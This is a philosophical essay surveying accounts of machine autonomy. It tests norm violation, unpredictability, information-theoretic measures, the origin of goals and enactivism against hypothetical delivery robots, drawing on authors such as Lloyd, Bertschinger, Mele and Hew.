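The two sides disagree less than it seems, partly because they mean different rules. The engineers' norms include traffic laws and seminar attendance, while Kant, Hooker and Kim are concerned with morality. An agent that never acted immorally would sometimes have to break an ordinary rule, as the Amsterdam office workers did when they deceived the police. Hooker and Kim's ideal machine must therefore be able to violate norms in the engineers' sense.

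"Capacity" is also ambiguous. Even the friend who cannot tell a lie is able to lie in the sense that what she does depends on her judgement. She knows the words, nothing prevents her from saying them, and she would lie if she came to believe that it would save someone's life. In another sense she cannot lie, because given what she now believes and cares about, there is no chance that she will lie to you about where she was last night.

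On a routine delivery N is in a similar position. It has no chance of crossing when the penalty for lateness is 4, but it would cross if the penalty were 25. P has neither kind of capacity, since no change in its estimates could lead it to cross. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues add a meaning that depends on the observer. They count a machine as able to do something forbidden if, as far as we know, it can.

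The engineers' arguments require only a capacity to violate norms that depends on the agent's judgement. Kant and Wolf deny that autonomy or responsibility requires a real chance of doing wrong, which is compatible with those arguments. Podschwadek's position is harder to place. When he says that a praiseworthy agent could have acted differently, he might mean only that it would have done so if it had reached a different conclusion about the rule. But he also says that such machines would be able to act against their own moral reasons, which is a stronger claim.

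A hypothetical robot S understands the purpose of traffic rules, can revise or reject them, and always does what it concludes is right. S has the first kind of capacity but no chance of acting against its conclusions. If self-government required such a chance, S's makers could supply it by having S ignore its conclusions in one of every hundred decisions, chosen at random. S would then sometimes do wrong, but those lapses would not be its own, just as robot C's crossings are not C's own.

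A defender of the stronger requirement would have to say that S must be able to choose wrongly for a reason, namely that it is tempted. The makers might give S a strong desire to finish its round early, which sometimes overrode its better judgement. When that happened, S would resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and it is hard to see why that should make it more self-governing than before.

At an ordinary red light, the original S would wait beside P, and a bystander would see no difference between them. If the light stuck on red while a patient needed the medicine, S would look both ways and cross, but P would take the footbridge. If the footbridge were closed, P would stay at the kerb.

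## The view that unpredictability marks autonomy

Anyone who understood how robot S reasons could have predicted that it would cross when the light got stuck on red. Some people would take this as evidence against S's autonomy, because a machine whose every move is predictable seems only to be carrying out instructions. Ada Lovelace made a similar point in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

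Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in his 1950 article on whether machines can think. He considered a version of her objection, that a machine can never surprise us, and replied that machines surprised him very often, mostly because he had calculated hastily or not at all. He thought the objection wrongly assumed that someone who knows a fact also knows at once everything that follows from it. For example, a programmer may know every rule in a chess program and still lose to it.

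Turing's reply shows that knowing a program is different from knowing what it will do. It is weaker evidence that the machine originated anything, since someone who calculated more carefully would have been less surprised by the same machine. Turing expected critics to say that the surprise was his own doing and no credit to the machine. He pointed out that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much mental work.

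### Machines that learn to choose

Lovelace's critics have a better case when a machine learns, because its makers may never have known how to order what it does. Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, connect this to responsibility. They divide a robot's decision into five stages: obtaining information, analysing it, generating alternatives, selecting one and acting. The results are predictable if programmers install the ethical rules, but a robot that learns from its own choices and mistakes may change how it generates and selects alternatives. It may then be impossible to predict its choice or explain it afterwards.

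Alaieri and Vellino hold that a robot is morally responsible for an action with ethical consequences if it selected the action from several alternatives and humans did not deterministically program the choice. They compare such robots to children who eventually learn to make their own decisions. But they think people can trust a robot only if its ethical decisions are predictable and explainable. They cite AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, but whose developers struggled to explain its errors or its brilliant moves. They therefore recommend giving robots fixed rules against catastrophic failures and letting them learn the rest.

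Learning and unpredictability do not always occur together, however. Suppose N's makers let it learn its penalty for crossing on red from a thousand deliveries, then fix the penalty at the learned value, 10. Nobody chose that number, but an engineer with a copy of the program can now predict every crossing. Robot C has learned nothing, yet it is unpredictable at every light. If a learning robot deserves more responsibility than C, this is presumably because it learned, and unpredictability is only a common side effect of learning.

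In *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, Simmler and Frischknecht (2020) make unpredictability one of the criteria in their five-level scale of technical autonomy. They observe that people tend to call something autonomous if they cannot trace how it works. At level 1, the same input always leads to the same output and the user can follow every step, as with a simple calculator. At level 2 the user can no longer follow the steps, and at level 3 the same input may lead to different outputs. Machines at level 4 also learn from experience, and those at level 5 can also gather data from other systems or the internet.

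Robot R belongs at level 1. P and N belong at level 1 or 2, depending on whether their users can see how they weigh their options. C belongs at level 3, since Simmler and Frischknecht give a deliberately built-in chance factor as a common example of that level. C therefore ranks above P, which compares routes, and N, which weighs a norm. The scale is meant to help managers and lawyers judge how far people can follow and control a machine. This ranking would be absurd if the scale measured self-government, and Simmler and Frischknecht note that Kant's idea of autonomy is far more demanding.

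### Deciders that cannot foresee themselves

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Lloyd (2012) argues that even a fully deterministic decision-maker, or "decider", cannot in general know what it will decide until it has decided. His argument adapts Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever finish running.

The version with a time limit is the most relevant to real machines. Suppose someone had a general method for predicting what any decider would answer to any yes-or-no problem, and the method never took longer than the time limit for the deciders themselves. They could use it to fill in a table of every decider that works within the limit. The table might begin like this:

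| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Decider 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

Now they build a contrary decider. Given problem 1, it uses the method to predict decider 1's answer and gives the opposite. It does the same with decider 2 on problem 2, and so on down the diagonal, so its answers begin No, Yes, No. It differs from every decider in the table on at least one problem, so it cannot be in the table. But if the method is fast enough, the contrary decider also works within the time limit, and the table should include it. This contradiction means that any general method of prediction must sometimes take longer than the decider it predicts.

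Lloyd concludes that the familiar feeling of not knowing what one will choose is a necessary part of choosing, whether or not the world is deterministic. He turns this into a test that a decider gives itself:

1. Am I a decider, meaning something that takes in what it needs for a decision, processes it and issues the decision?
2. Do I decide by recursive reasoning, meaning a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
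3. Can I simulate, at least in part, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Anything that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to simulate itself. Lloyd says a phone's operating system seems to meet all the criteria, though he adds that this does not make it conscious. It can run any program if it has enough memory, and when it allocates memory and processing time, it has to account for what it needs itself. P fails the third question because it simulates routes but not how it chooses between them.

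The test is about whether a decider will believe itself free, and Lloyd leaves open whether that belief is true. He says readers who think free will is compatible with determinism can take his results as justifying a central feature of free will, while those who disagree can take them as explaining an illusion.

His proof also allows a good deal of prediction. He writes that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the decider, but his own story about a restaurant in Santa Fe suggests otherwise. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would. The proof rules out only a shortcut that works for every decider and every problem, so it allows hers, which worked for one man in one restaurant.

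The proof is about the number of computing steps, not seconds, so a faster machine can still predict P's choice before P makes it. An engineer could run a copy of P on a chip ten times as fast and announce the choice while P was still computing it.

### Who is unable to predict the machine

Lloyd could not predict what he would choose for lunch, but his wife could, so whether a choice is predictable depends on the observer. Anyone who calls a machine unpredictable likewise needs to specify who is trying to predict it and what they know.

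Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders made this dependence part of their definition of an agent in 2004. They describe every system at a "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer takes into account. At a given level, a system is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt (their sense of "autonomous"), and can change the rules by which it changes state. One of their examples is a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. An observer who sees only its moves over many games sees it change how it plays, while one who can also see the learning procedure sees it apply the same fixed rule throughout.

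Robot N also looks different from different levels. Suppose three in ten of its deliveries are urgent. A bystander who cannot see the package labels can learn only that N crosses on red about 30 per cent of the time. Her best guess is always that it will wait, and she will be wrong at about three red lights in ten. A colleague who can read the labels will soon notice that N crosses when it carries an urgent package, and will then predict every crossing correctly. N therefore seems mechanical to the colleague, though the bystander sees it as moving on its own initiative.

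Simmler and Frischknecht's third level depends on the observer too. They count a program as indetermined if it has built-in chance or depends on an outside variable that its programmers could not know when they wrote it. A heating system that adjusts to tomorrow's weather would give different outputs for the same input only because the weather is not counted as part of the input.

A machine can be unpredictable to its makers because somebody else controls it. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the messages people sent it, and malicious users soon taught it to make racist remarks. Alaieri and Vellino cite Tay as an adaptable machine that was hard to trust because its programmers could not predict it. Although Microsoft had lost control of Tay, the chatbot was hardly governing itself, since the users who taught it the remarks could presumably predict them better than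 its programmers could.

Unpredictability depends on the observer, so it is a poor guide to self-government unless self-government does too. The test by Dyrkolbotn and colleagues had the same weakness, since a traffic officer who received a copy of N's program had to reclassify N.

A defender could define unpredictability relative to an ideal observer who knows the whole program, everything the machine has sensed and every stored number. Autonomy would then no longer depend on an observer's ignorance, but most of the machines would no longer count as autonomous. The ideal observer can predict P, N, AlphaGo and any other program that runs deterministically, however much it has learned. Only a machine that uses real chance would still be unpredictable.

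### Why chance is not control

Suppose that C's makers replaced its random-number program with a device that detects radioactive decay, which happens by chance according to standard quantum mechanics. Even the ideal observer could then only guess whether C would cross. But C would have no more control over its action than before, because the decay would determine what it did. An agent does not control an action that a random event determines, so such an action is a poor example of self-government.

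Lloyd recounts how scientists came round to this objection. In 1928 the astronomer Arthur Eddington announced that quantum theory had removed physics' moral opposition to free will, and the physicist Arthur Compton suggested how the brain might amplify tiny chance events into decisions. Both later backtracked. Lloyd remarks that people usually toss a coin when they cannot decide for themselves, and the result of the toss then settles the choice.

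Some definitions of agency explicitly rule out chance. Farnsworth (2018), *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, requires an agent to have at least two alternatives open to it, a non-random internal process that generates its "will", and the ability to act differently in similar circumstances if it has generated a different will. C has the alternatives but lacks the non-random process. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who devised a game in which a computer tries to predict a person's choices, admitted that being predictable does not mean being unfree, according to Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones*.

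An agent can still have a good reason to use chance. If thieves learned which route P takes with valuable medicine, P might do best to choose at random between two equally fast routes, and it could work this out by comparing the likely losses. The thieves could then no longer predict its route. P's decision to choose at random is evidence of its control, but the unpredictability is not, because P's route would be just as hard to predict if its designers had built in the random choice without P deciding to use it.

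### Chance followed by selection

Another way to answer the objection is to confine chance to an early stage of deciding. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who believed that free will is compatible with determinism, described such a model in 1978. In the first stage, a partly undetermined process brings considerations to the agent's mind. In the second, the agent rejects those that seem irrelevant and reasons from the rest to a decision. When someone chooses a university, chance may affect which considerations occur to her, but her choice still depends on how she judges them. Dennett thought that a deterministic process would work as well as real chance in the first stage if it produced sufficiently varied ideas.

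A robot that works this way has some control over its route but remains partly unpredictable. Suppose ten routes lead to a patient, and the robot draws three of them at random, estimates how long each will take and follows the quickest. It will find the best of the ten routes 30 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a robot that follows a single route drawn at random. Its route will have an average rank of 2.75, where 1 is the quickest, compared with 5.5 for the other robot.

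But a third robot that estimated all ten routes would always take the best one, and an observer with the same estimates could always predict its choice. In this example, control comes entirely from the selecting stage, and the random stage only limits the robot's options. Random suggestions are valuable when there are too many options to list, as in most of life. Even then, they help because the agent then judges them.

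Projective simulation, a learning program designed by Hans Briegel and his colleagues, places a random process between perception and action. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, uses it to study how an agent comes to control what it does. The program's memory is a network of "clips", which are short pieces of remembered experience. A perception excites one clip, which excites a neighbouring clip with a certain probability, and so on. This random walk replays past experience and may combine pieces of it into sequences that never happened. The agent acts when the walk reaches a clip with suitable features.

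Räz illustrates the simplest version with a game in which an attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right. The agent has to block the attacker by moving the same way, but at first does not know what the arrows mean. Every connection in memory has a weight, and the chance of following a connection is its weight divided by the total weight of all the connections leading from the same clip. Suppose the clip for the left arrow leads to "move left" and "move right", each with a weight of 1, so the agent chooses each with a probability of 50 per cent. If each successful block adds 1 to the weight of the connection it used, three successes raise the weight of "move left" to 4, and the probability that the agent moves left when it sees that arrow rises to 80 per cent.

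Briegel and Thomas Müller argued in 2015 that such a program can count as an agent even though it involves chance, because the memory that produces its actions comes from its own history of learning. Räz agrees that learning is essential, because he thinks an agent must own the mechanism that leads to its actions and can acquire ownership only by learning. His thin notion of agency does not require the agent to have reasons. He also denies that depending on the past is enough for control. He thinks the dispute over determinism can be set aside because a probabilistic program can run in a deterministic or an indeterministic world.

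Learning makes this agent easier to predict. At first, an observer who guesses its response to a left arrow will be right only half the time, but after three successes an observer who guesses "left" will be right 80 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent of responses are mistakes the agent has not yet learned to avoid. If the agent has gained control, it has done so while becoming more predictable, which is the opposite of what the unpredictability view suggests.

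It is also doubtful whether the simplest version deliberates, because a single walk from an arrow to a movement involves no comparison. To meet the three conditions for deliberation, the agent would have to make several walks before acting, keep track of each one's result, and choose between them.

### Measuring dependence on an agent's own past

If unpredictability alone is not enough, a measure of autonomy has to separate behaviour that comes from an agent's own past from behaviour caused by chance or outside influences. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) proposed such a measure in *Autonomy*, and called it tentative. It combines two ideas that *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), which builds on their work, calls non-heteronomy and self-determination. An agent is non-heteronomous if the history of its environment does not determine what it does, and self-determining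 if its own earlier states help determine what it does.

The measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If X can take several values x with probabilities p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Write Xₙ for the agent's state at step n, and E for the history of its environment up to then. The measure is

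A = H(Xₙ₊₁ | E) − H(Xₙ₊₁ | Xₙ, E)

The first term is the uncertainty about the agent's next state that remains for someone who knows the environment's history. It is 0 if the environment determines what the agent does. The second term is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the agent's present state. Subtracting it removes whatever is due to chance. The result, called conditional mutual information, is how much knowing the agent's present state reduces uncertainty about its next state for someone who already knows the environment's history.

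Suppose the light is always red, so the environment provides no information, and let an agent's state be what it does at each light. The robots and a blinking lamp then score as follows.

| Machine | Entropy of its next state | Entropy once its present state is known | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, which always waits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, which crosses at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robot that repeats its last action nine times in ten | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
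| Robot that alternates, from a random start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blinking lamp, from a random start | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The measure handles the objection about chance well, because C scores 0 even though it is as unpredictable as a machine with two options can be. But the blinking lamp gets the highest score possible for a machine with two states, and a lamp that cycled through eight colours from a random start would score even higher, at 3 bits.

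P and N do no better than R. P always waits in these conditions, so its entropy is 0. If the urgency of N's packages counts as part of the environment, it determines what N does, and N scores 0. If urgency doesn't count, the entropy of N's next action is 0.88 bits. But when urgent packages arrive at random, N's last action doesn't help predict its next one, so N still scores 0. The measure therefore doesn't detect deliberation or the capacity to violate norms.

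The alternating robot's perfect score of 1 bit comes from a single random event, which decided whether it started by waiting or by crossing, and whose outcome its memory has preserved ever since. For an observer who knew how the robot started, both the entropy of its behaviour and its score would be 0. Bertschinger (2009), in a research summary also called *Autonomy*, reports a close relationship between the measure and memory, and the example shows that a machine's memory may hold only the outcome of a random event.

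### Where the agent ends and the environment begins

The environment term matters when the lights change. Suppose they alternate between red and green, and R waits after seeing red and crosses after seeing green. R's actions then alternate too, so its next action can be fully predicted from its last one. But it can already be fully predicted from the lights, so R correctly scores 0.

Subtracting the environment's contribution is less fair to an agent that has shaped its environment. Imagine a robot with no memory that flips a switch on a lamp post after each crossing and uses the switch to decide what to do next time. It alternates just like the robot in the table, but it scores 0, because the switch is part of the environment. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues, in a working-paper version of the proposal, say that the measure works well when the system cannot influence its environment at all.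 When the system fully controls its environment, they recommend ignoring the environment's history and using a simpler measure:

A* = H(Xₙ₊₁) − H(Xₙ₊₁ | Xₙ)

This measure gives 1 bit both to the robot with the switch and to R at the alternating lights, although R controls nothing there. Most real agents only partly influence their surroundings, so neither formula fits them exactly.

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Information Theory of Individuality* that A* can be smaller than A, even though A* does not account for the environment's contribution. Suppose a robot switches between two actions whenever someone has pressed a button, and people press it half the time, at random. Knowing only the robot's present action doesn't help predict its next one, so A* is 0. Also knowing whether the button was pressed makes the next action certain, so A is 1 bit. The agent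 and environment determine the result jointly, and there is no simple way to divide the credit between them.

Krakauer and colleagues also show that neither score can fall when the system's boundary expands to include more of its surroundings. R alone scores 0 at the alternating lights, but R and the lights together, started at random, score 1 bit. Krakauer and colleagues use this property to look for biological individuals, enlarging a candidate system until it stops getting better at predicting its own future. The property also means that a robot's score can't be interpreted until someone decides what belongs to the machine.

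### A comparison on evolved agents

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compared this measure with many others on small simulated agents. Each agent had a network of sensors, motors and at most four hidden units. The agents had to follow a path with turns marked by symbols, and their wiring evolved by random mutation and selection over tens of thousands of generations.

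The task had three versions. In the easiest, one symbol always meant left and another always meant right. In the second, the two symbols swapped meanings at random between trials, so an agent had to find out what they meant and remember it. The third had four symbols with random meanings. Albantakis ran 50 independent evolutions for each version and took one agent from the last generation of each evolution. All 50 agents completed every path in the easiest version, compared with 31 in the second and 16 in the third. She compared these 97 successful agents, which performed about equally well but had very different networks.

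She calculated Bertschinger and colleagues' measure from the agents' activity during the task, using the last four sensor readings as the environment's history. The agents scored close to 0 in the easiest version and about 1 bit in the other two, and scores varied very little between agents doing the same version. In the second version, the bit probably records which symbol meant left. The measure therefore mostly reflected the memory that the task required, and hardly distinguished agents that met this requirement in different ways.

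Albantakis adds that this bit might vanish if the calculation included more past sensor readings, since the agent had learned the symbols' meaning from its environment. With a long enough history, the measure may capture only random noise inside the network. She thinks discounting memory altogether would be a mistake, because an agent that remembers does not depend only on what it currently senses.

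Albantakis also considered a causal version of Bertschinger and colleagues' measure, based on how an agent would respond if an experimenter put it into each of its possible states, rather than only on the states it happened to pass through. Scores on this version varied considerably between agents doing the same task. So did scores on a measure of how far the hidden units, as opposed to the sensors, caused an agent's movements. This second measure did not correlate with any of the other measures of autonomy. One agent scored high on it and low on the causal version, while another had a low score on it and an intermediate score on the causal version.

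These results support her conclusion that how a system produces its behaviour matters, and that two systems that behave the same way may differ widely in autonomy. They do not establish which measure is right, because there was no independent test of the agents' autonomy to check the scores against. The agents were also tiny, and their networks did not change during their lifetimes.

The sharpest contrast was between feedforward networks, in which signals pass in one direction, and recurrent networks, in which they can loop back. Agents of both kinds solved all three versions of the task. Becker (2022), in *Mind and Machine*, reports Albantakis's view that only the recurrent ones should count as autonomous. Becker compares a feedforward network to a knee jerking under a doctor's hammer, and a recurrent one to a dancer's kick, which draws on the music and the steps she has learned. *Recurrent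 neural networks in synthetic cells* proposes recurrent networks for artificial cells on similar grounds, so that the cells can keep an internal state that their surroundings only partly determine.

The experiment gives only limited support for drawing the line there. Integrated information, a measure taken from a theory of consciousness, is 0 for feedforward networks by definition, so the agents' scores of 0 were not a discovery. Each feedforward agent also had at least one hidden unit that fed its output back to itself, so none was purely feedforward. This feedback let some of them remember what the symbols meant. Loops are also not sufficient for autonomy. Two lamps wired so that each copies the other's last state form a recurrent network, but hardly anyone would say that they govern themselves.

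A language model is feedforward within a single pass, so it would score 0 for integrated information on that pass. But each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, much as the robot without a memory reads its switch on the lamp post. On Bertschinger and colleagues' measure, the model can score high if the text counts as part of the agent, but it scores 0 if the text counts as part of the environment, because everything the model carries over from one token to the next is in the text or can be recalculated from it.

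## Views that look to the origin of goals or to several dimensions at once

People supplied the goal of every machine described so far, whether it was to deliver medicine, win at chess or continue a text. Tests for deliberation, norm violation or unpredictability don't take this into account, because they concern how a machine works and not where its goals came from. Some philosophers think that an agent's autonomy depends on the origin of its goals. Others doubt that any single property can determine whether an agent is autonomous and describe agents along several dimensions, and a few prefer not to call machines autonomous at all.

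### Aims that somebody else installed

Arguments that robots cannot be responsible often name a capacity that robots lack, such as suffering or reflecting on their own desires. Hakli and Mäkelä point out that roboticists can always promise to build the missing capacity into the next generation. They therefore grant robots all of these capacities for the sake of argument, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to examine their own values, and argue that such a robot could still lack autonomy because of how it acquired these capacities.

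They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase the competing ones. Beth now works as hard as Ann and loves it. When she reflects on her new life, she fully approves of it.

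Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. The two women now have the same relevant psychology, so the difference must lie in their histories. If he is right, reflective endorsement of the kind Frankfurt and Korsgaard describe is not enough for autonomy, because Beth endorses her values as firmly as Ann does.

On Mele's account, a value is not authentically an agent's own if the agent can't get rid of it or greatly weaken it, and did not arrange this. This condition applies to Beth, but not to a smoker who paid a hypnotist to make her hate cigarettes.

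A robot differs from Beth because it had no earlier values for anyone to erase. Mele covers this case by imagining a devil who creates an agent with some values already fixed in place. The devil overrides nothing, since the agent did not exist before, but Mele still counts those values as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots:

1. A robot needs some objective, such as a reward function (a rule that scores what it does), or it will do nothing at all, not even learn.
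2. Engineers supply this objective, and the robot seems unable to get rid of it.
3. The objective is therefore compelled, and not authentically the robot's own.
4. This undermines the robot's responsibility for actions that stem from the objective.

Learning does not help, because the objective guides what the robot learns. Even if N learned its own penalty for crossing on red, it would do so to deliver promptly, a goal its makers chose.

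Hakli and Mäkelä contrast robots with a man whose tyrannical father, a soldier, raises him to be one too. He becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy after a couple of years of killing, abandons nearly all his values and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether anyone could imagine a similar story about a robot, such as one that got bored with factory work and took up mathematics.

### Whether people are any different

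People do not choose their genes or their upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that outside causes may determine a person's character, but argue that only some kinds of determination undermine autonomy. The mercenary could still give up what his father had taught him, but the robot cannot drop the objective it was engineered to have.

This reply works for a taste for soldiering, but some human attitudes are about as hard to give up as a reward function. Most parents could not stop caring about their children if they tried. Natural selection presumably explains much of this devotion, but Hakli and Mäkelä cannot make an exception for it on the ground that nobody designed it, because they follow Mele in holding that a compulsion need not come from an agent. Either parents' love for their children is not authentically their own, which is hard to believe, or an agent can be autonomous with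 a value that it neither chose nor can give up.

The mercenary's change of heart also started from a value he already held. He probably gave up soldiering because he could not bear the suffering he caused, and he may not have chosen to care about suffering. A robot with several built-in objectives might revise one in a similar way. Suppose P's makers gave it the aims of delivering promptly and not hurting people, and let it adjust the weight of each in light of the other. After enough near misses on the pavement, P might stop delivering during rush hour. It would still differ from the mercenary in how many of its values it could revise, but that is a difference of degree.

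Hakli and Mäkelä say they want to find support for a common intuition about robots, not to settle whether robots can be responsible. Their argument supports the intuition for robots with a single fixed objective, but it gives less reason to think that engineering itself is the problem.

### Who supplied the rules

Hew (2015), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, proposes a way to rule out that a machine deserves praise or blame. One lists whatever supplied the machine with its rules, then whatever supplied those suppliers with theirs, and so on. If every chain reaches an outside human after a finite number of steps, the machine is not a moral agent, and the humans at the ends of the chains are responsible for what it does.

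A mousetrap's designer directly gives it the rule that it should snap shut when the pressure on its trigger exceeds a threshold. A learning robot gets its present rules from a learning program, but a human wrote that program, and it does not change. Hew finds a similar fixed part in self-modifying code and in simulated evolution, where programmers specify how candidate solutions vary and which survive. A neural network might escape this dependence on rules from humans if its units came to supply one another's rules, but not if people determined its connections by training it.

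Adding more machines to the chain does not make the last one autonomous. Suppose an engineer builds a machine that builds another machine, and so on for a thousand generations, and the last one builds a mousetrap. Because the mousetrap is an ordinary one, Hew sees no reason why the engineer should be less responsible for it. Likewise, a language model that wrote the training program for its successor would not make the successor autonomous, because the chain would still lead back through the older model to people.

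A machine could escape its original rules by repeatedly rewriting the system that supplies them, until the new rules bore no resemblance to the old. In 2015 Hew considered this beyond foreseeable technology but did not call it impossible.

Hew exempts an adult human because she helps supply her own rules. This assumes an answer to the objection that her parents and teachers supplied many of them, and that she acquired others through ways of learning she did not design. If she still counts as a supplier, it is unclear why a robot that learns from its own deliveries does not.

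Hew can reply that a programmer wrote the robot's method of learning, whereas no human wrote hers. But that makes the condition depend on whether the source was human. Suppose lightning damaged N's memory and changed its penalty for crossing on red from 10 to 3. The condition would no longer rule N out, because no human supplied the new number, even though N played no more part in setting the 3 than the 10. Hew's condition is more useful for finding the people responsible for a machine than for testing whether the machine governs itself.

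### Training and programming

P's designers wrote its goal into its program. The makers of a trained system instead adjust its internal numbers until its outputs score well, and they may not know what goal it has learned. If engineers reward a robot for reaching patients, but train it in a district where every patient's house has a ramp, the robot may learn to head for ramps. In another district, it would then deliver medicine to other buildings with ramps, such as the public library.

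Nobody gave the robot that aim, so training can produce goals that a machine's makers did not choose or want. The finished robot may also lack the reward function, since engineers can turn off the scoring once training ends and leave only the learned behavior. Hakli and Mäkelä's description therefore better fits a robot that keeps scoring itself than one whose training is over.

On Mele's account, neither difference makes the robot more autonomous. The robot did not arrange to care about ramps and cannot stop caring about them, so its aim is compelled even though nobody intended it. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current systems have genuine agency or autonomy, partly because they operate within the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives. The ramp-seeking robot's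 objective was not exactly pre-programmed, but the robot had no part in choosing it.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) take a more generous view in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. They accept that a designer sets the initial goals of every autonomous system, and they metaphorically count "mother nature" as a designer. To be an agent, a system must also develop new goals from its individual experience. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from its companions to crack open food with a stone may then try to crack open anything else it finds. On this view, a robot's origin does not disqualify it from being an agent as long as it can develop goals beyond those it started with.

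N cannot do this, since it never forms a new goal. In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that language-model agents were not yet agents either, because people still prescribed what they should learn and how. They were more impressed by a 2023 simulation by Park and colleagues, in which a language model controlled the inhabitants of a virtual village. Each character started with a paragraph about its job and relationships, remembered what happened to it, and made plans accordingly. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought one could argue that the characters were genuine agents inside the village, although the characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or invented events.

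### Aims that come from staying alive

Enactivism, a school of thought in cognitive science, traces an agent's aims to its need to maintain itself. One of its founders, the biologist Francisco Varela, described autonomy in terms of autopoiesis, or self-production. The philosopher Michael Wheeler summarises the idea in his handbook chapter *Autonomy*. A self-organising system is autonomous if its own processes produce and maintain the boundary that makes it a single thing, and determine which disturbances it can undergo without losing its organisation. For example, a living cell's chemistry builds its membrane, and the membrane holds the chemistry together.

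In 2005, Willem Haselager brought this idea into the debate about robots. He suggested that a system's goals are its own because of its body and its ongoing attempt to keep that body stable. A cell that fails to find food dies, so finding food matters to the cell. When P is late, the patient suffers and the manufacturer may lose a customer, but nothing happens to P.

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, use the enactive view to compare kinds of AI. They ask whether a system can assess how well it is doing, and whether the standard it uses comes from the system itself. Their answers are roughly as follows.

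| Kind of system | Assesses its own performance | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Program that learns from labelled examples | No | The people who chose the labels |
| Classical planner | Only checks whether it has met a fixed goal | Whoever set the goal |
| Controller that tracks a target, such as a temperature | Yes, from moment to moment | Whoever set the target |
| Program that learns from rewards | Yes, including delayed results | Whoever wrote the reward function |
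| Program that rewards itself for learning | Yes | Partly its own activity |
| Living organism | Yes | Its need to maintain itself |

Rafiee and Sutton put language models in the top row, because the models learn by imitating human text and cannot evaluate their outputs without outside signals. This description fits a model's initial training better than it fits the language-model agent in *PreFlect*, which checks its plans for likely failures before acting. But that agent's standards come from its training and its task, so checking its plans does not make those standards its own.

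It is unclear what self-maintenance would mean for a machine. Rafiee and Sutton mention battery charge, intact hardware and learned competence as possibilities, but leave the question open. If P's battery runs flat, someone can charge it the next morning and P will carry on as before, whereas nobody can restart a dead cell. P's makers could have it erase its own program when the battery ran out. P would then have something to lose, but it is hard to see why this would make delivering medicine any more its own aim.

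An enactivist could reply that the erasing device is just another part that the makers added, and that self-maintenance must involve the agent's whole organisation, as it does in a cell. The reply is fair, but by that standard almost no robot that engineers assemble from finished parts would count as autonomous, whatever it could do.

A different difficulty is that a hunger striker puts a political aim ahead of her own survival, yet few people would call her less self-governing for it. A bacterium, by contrast, maintains itself very well, but Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deny that single-celled organisms are agents, because their reactions to things such as light seem to depend entirely on their species and not on what the individual has learned. Self-maintenance may explain why food matters to a bacterium, but the bacterium does not choose its aims.

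Some enactivists also recognise "sensorimotor autonomy", in which patterns of behaviour, such as habits, maintain themselves by being exercised. This might cover a campaigner's way of life better than bodily survival does. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) compares this notion and autopoiesis with the traditional intention-based account of agency to decide whether a group, or a person and a machine together, can be an autonomous agent.

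### Boden's three aspects of control

Wheeler treats autonomy in machines as control over oneself, and stresses that this does not require controlling every cause. For example, a footballer who cannot control the wind can still use it to bend a free kick into the goal. Control can also come in degrees. Wheeler builds on a 1996 analysis by Margaret Boden, who distinguished three aspects of control.

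The first is how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour. Two robots that leave the factory identical may respond differently to the same junction a year later, because one has worked in a village and the other in a city. Their present surroundings and original program then no longer fully explain what they do.

Boden also asks how far those mechanisms arise within the system rather than from outside design. Behaviour arises within the system in Craig Reynolds's simulation of flocking birds. Each bird follows three rules, which are roughly to avoid crowding its neighbours, stay near them, and match their speed. The birds form a flock that holds together as it passes obstacles, although none of the rules is about the flock as a whole. Such self-organisation is not enough for autonomy, since it also occurs, as Wheeler notes, in slime moulds and some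 chemical reactions.

Her remaining aspect is how far an agent can reflect on its own mechanisms and selectively change them. People do this when, for example, they notice that they always interrupt others and decide to stop. According to Wheeler, older AI programs may still be the best models of this ability because they store their rules in an explicit, language-like form that a program can inspect and edit.

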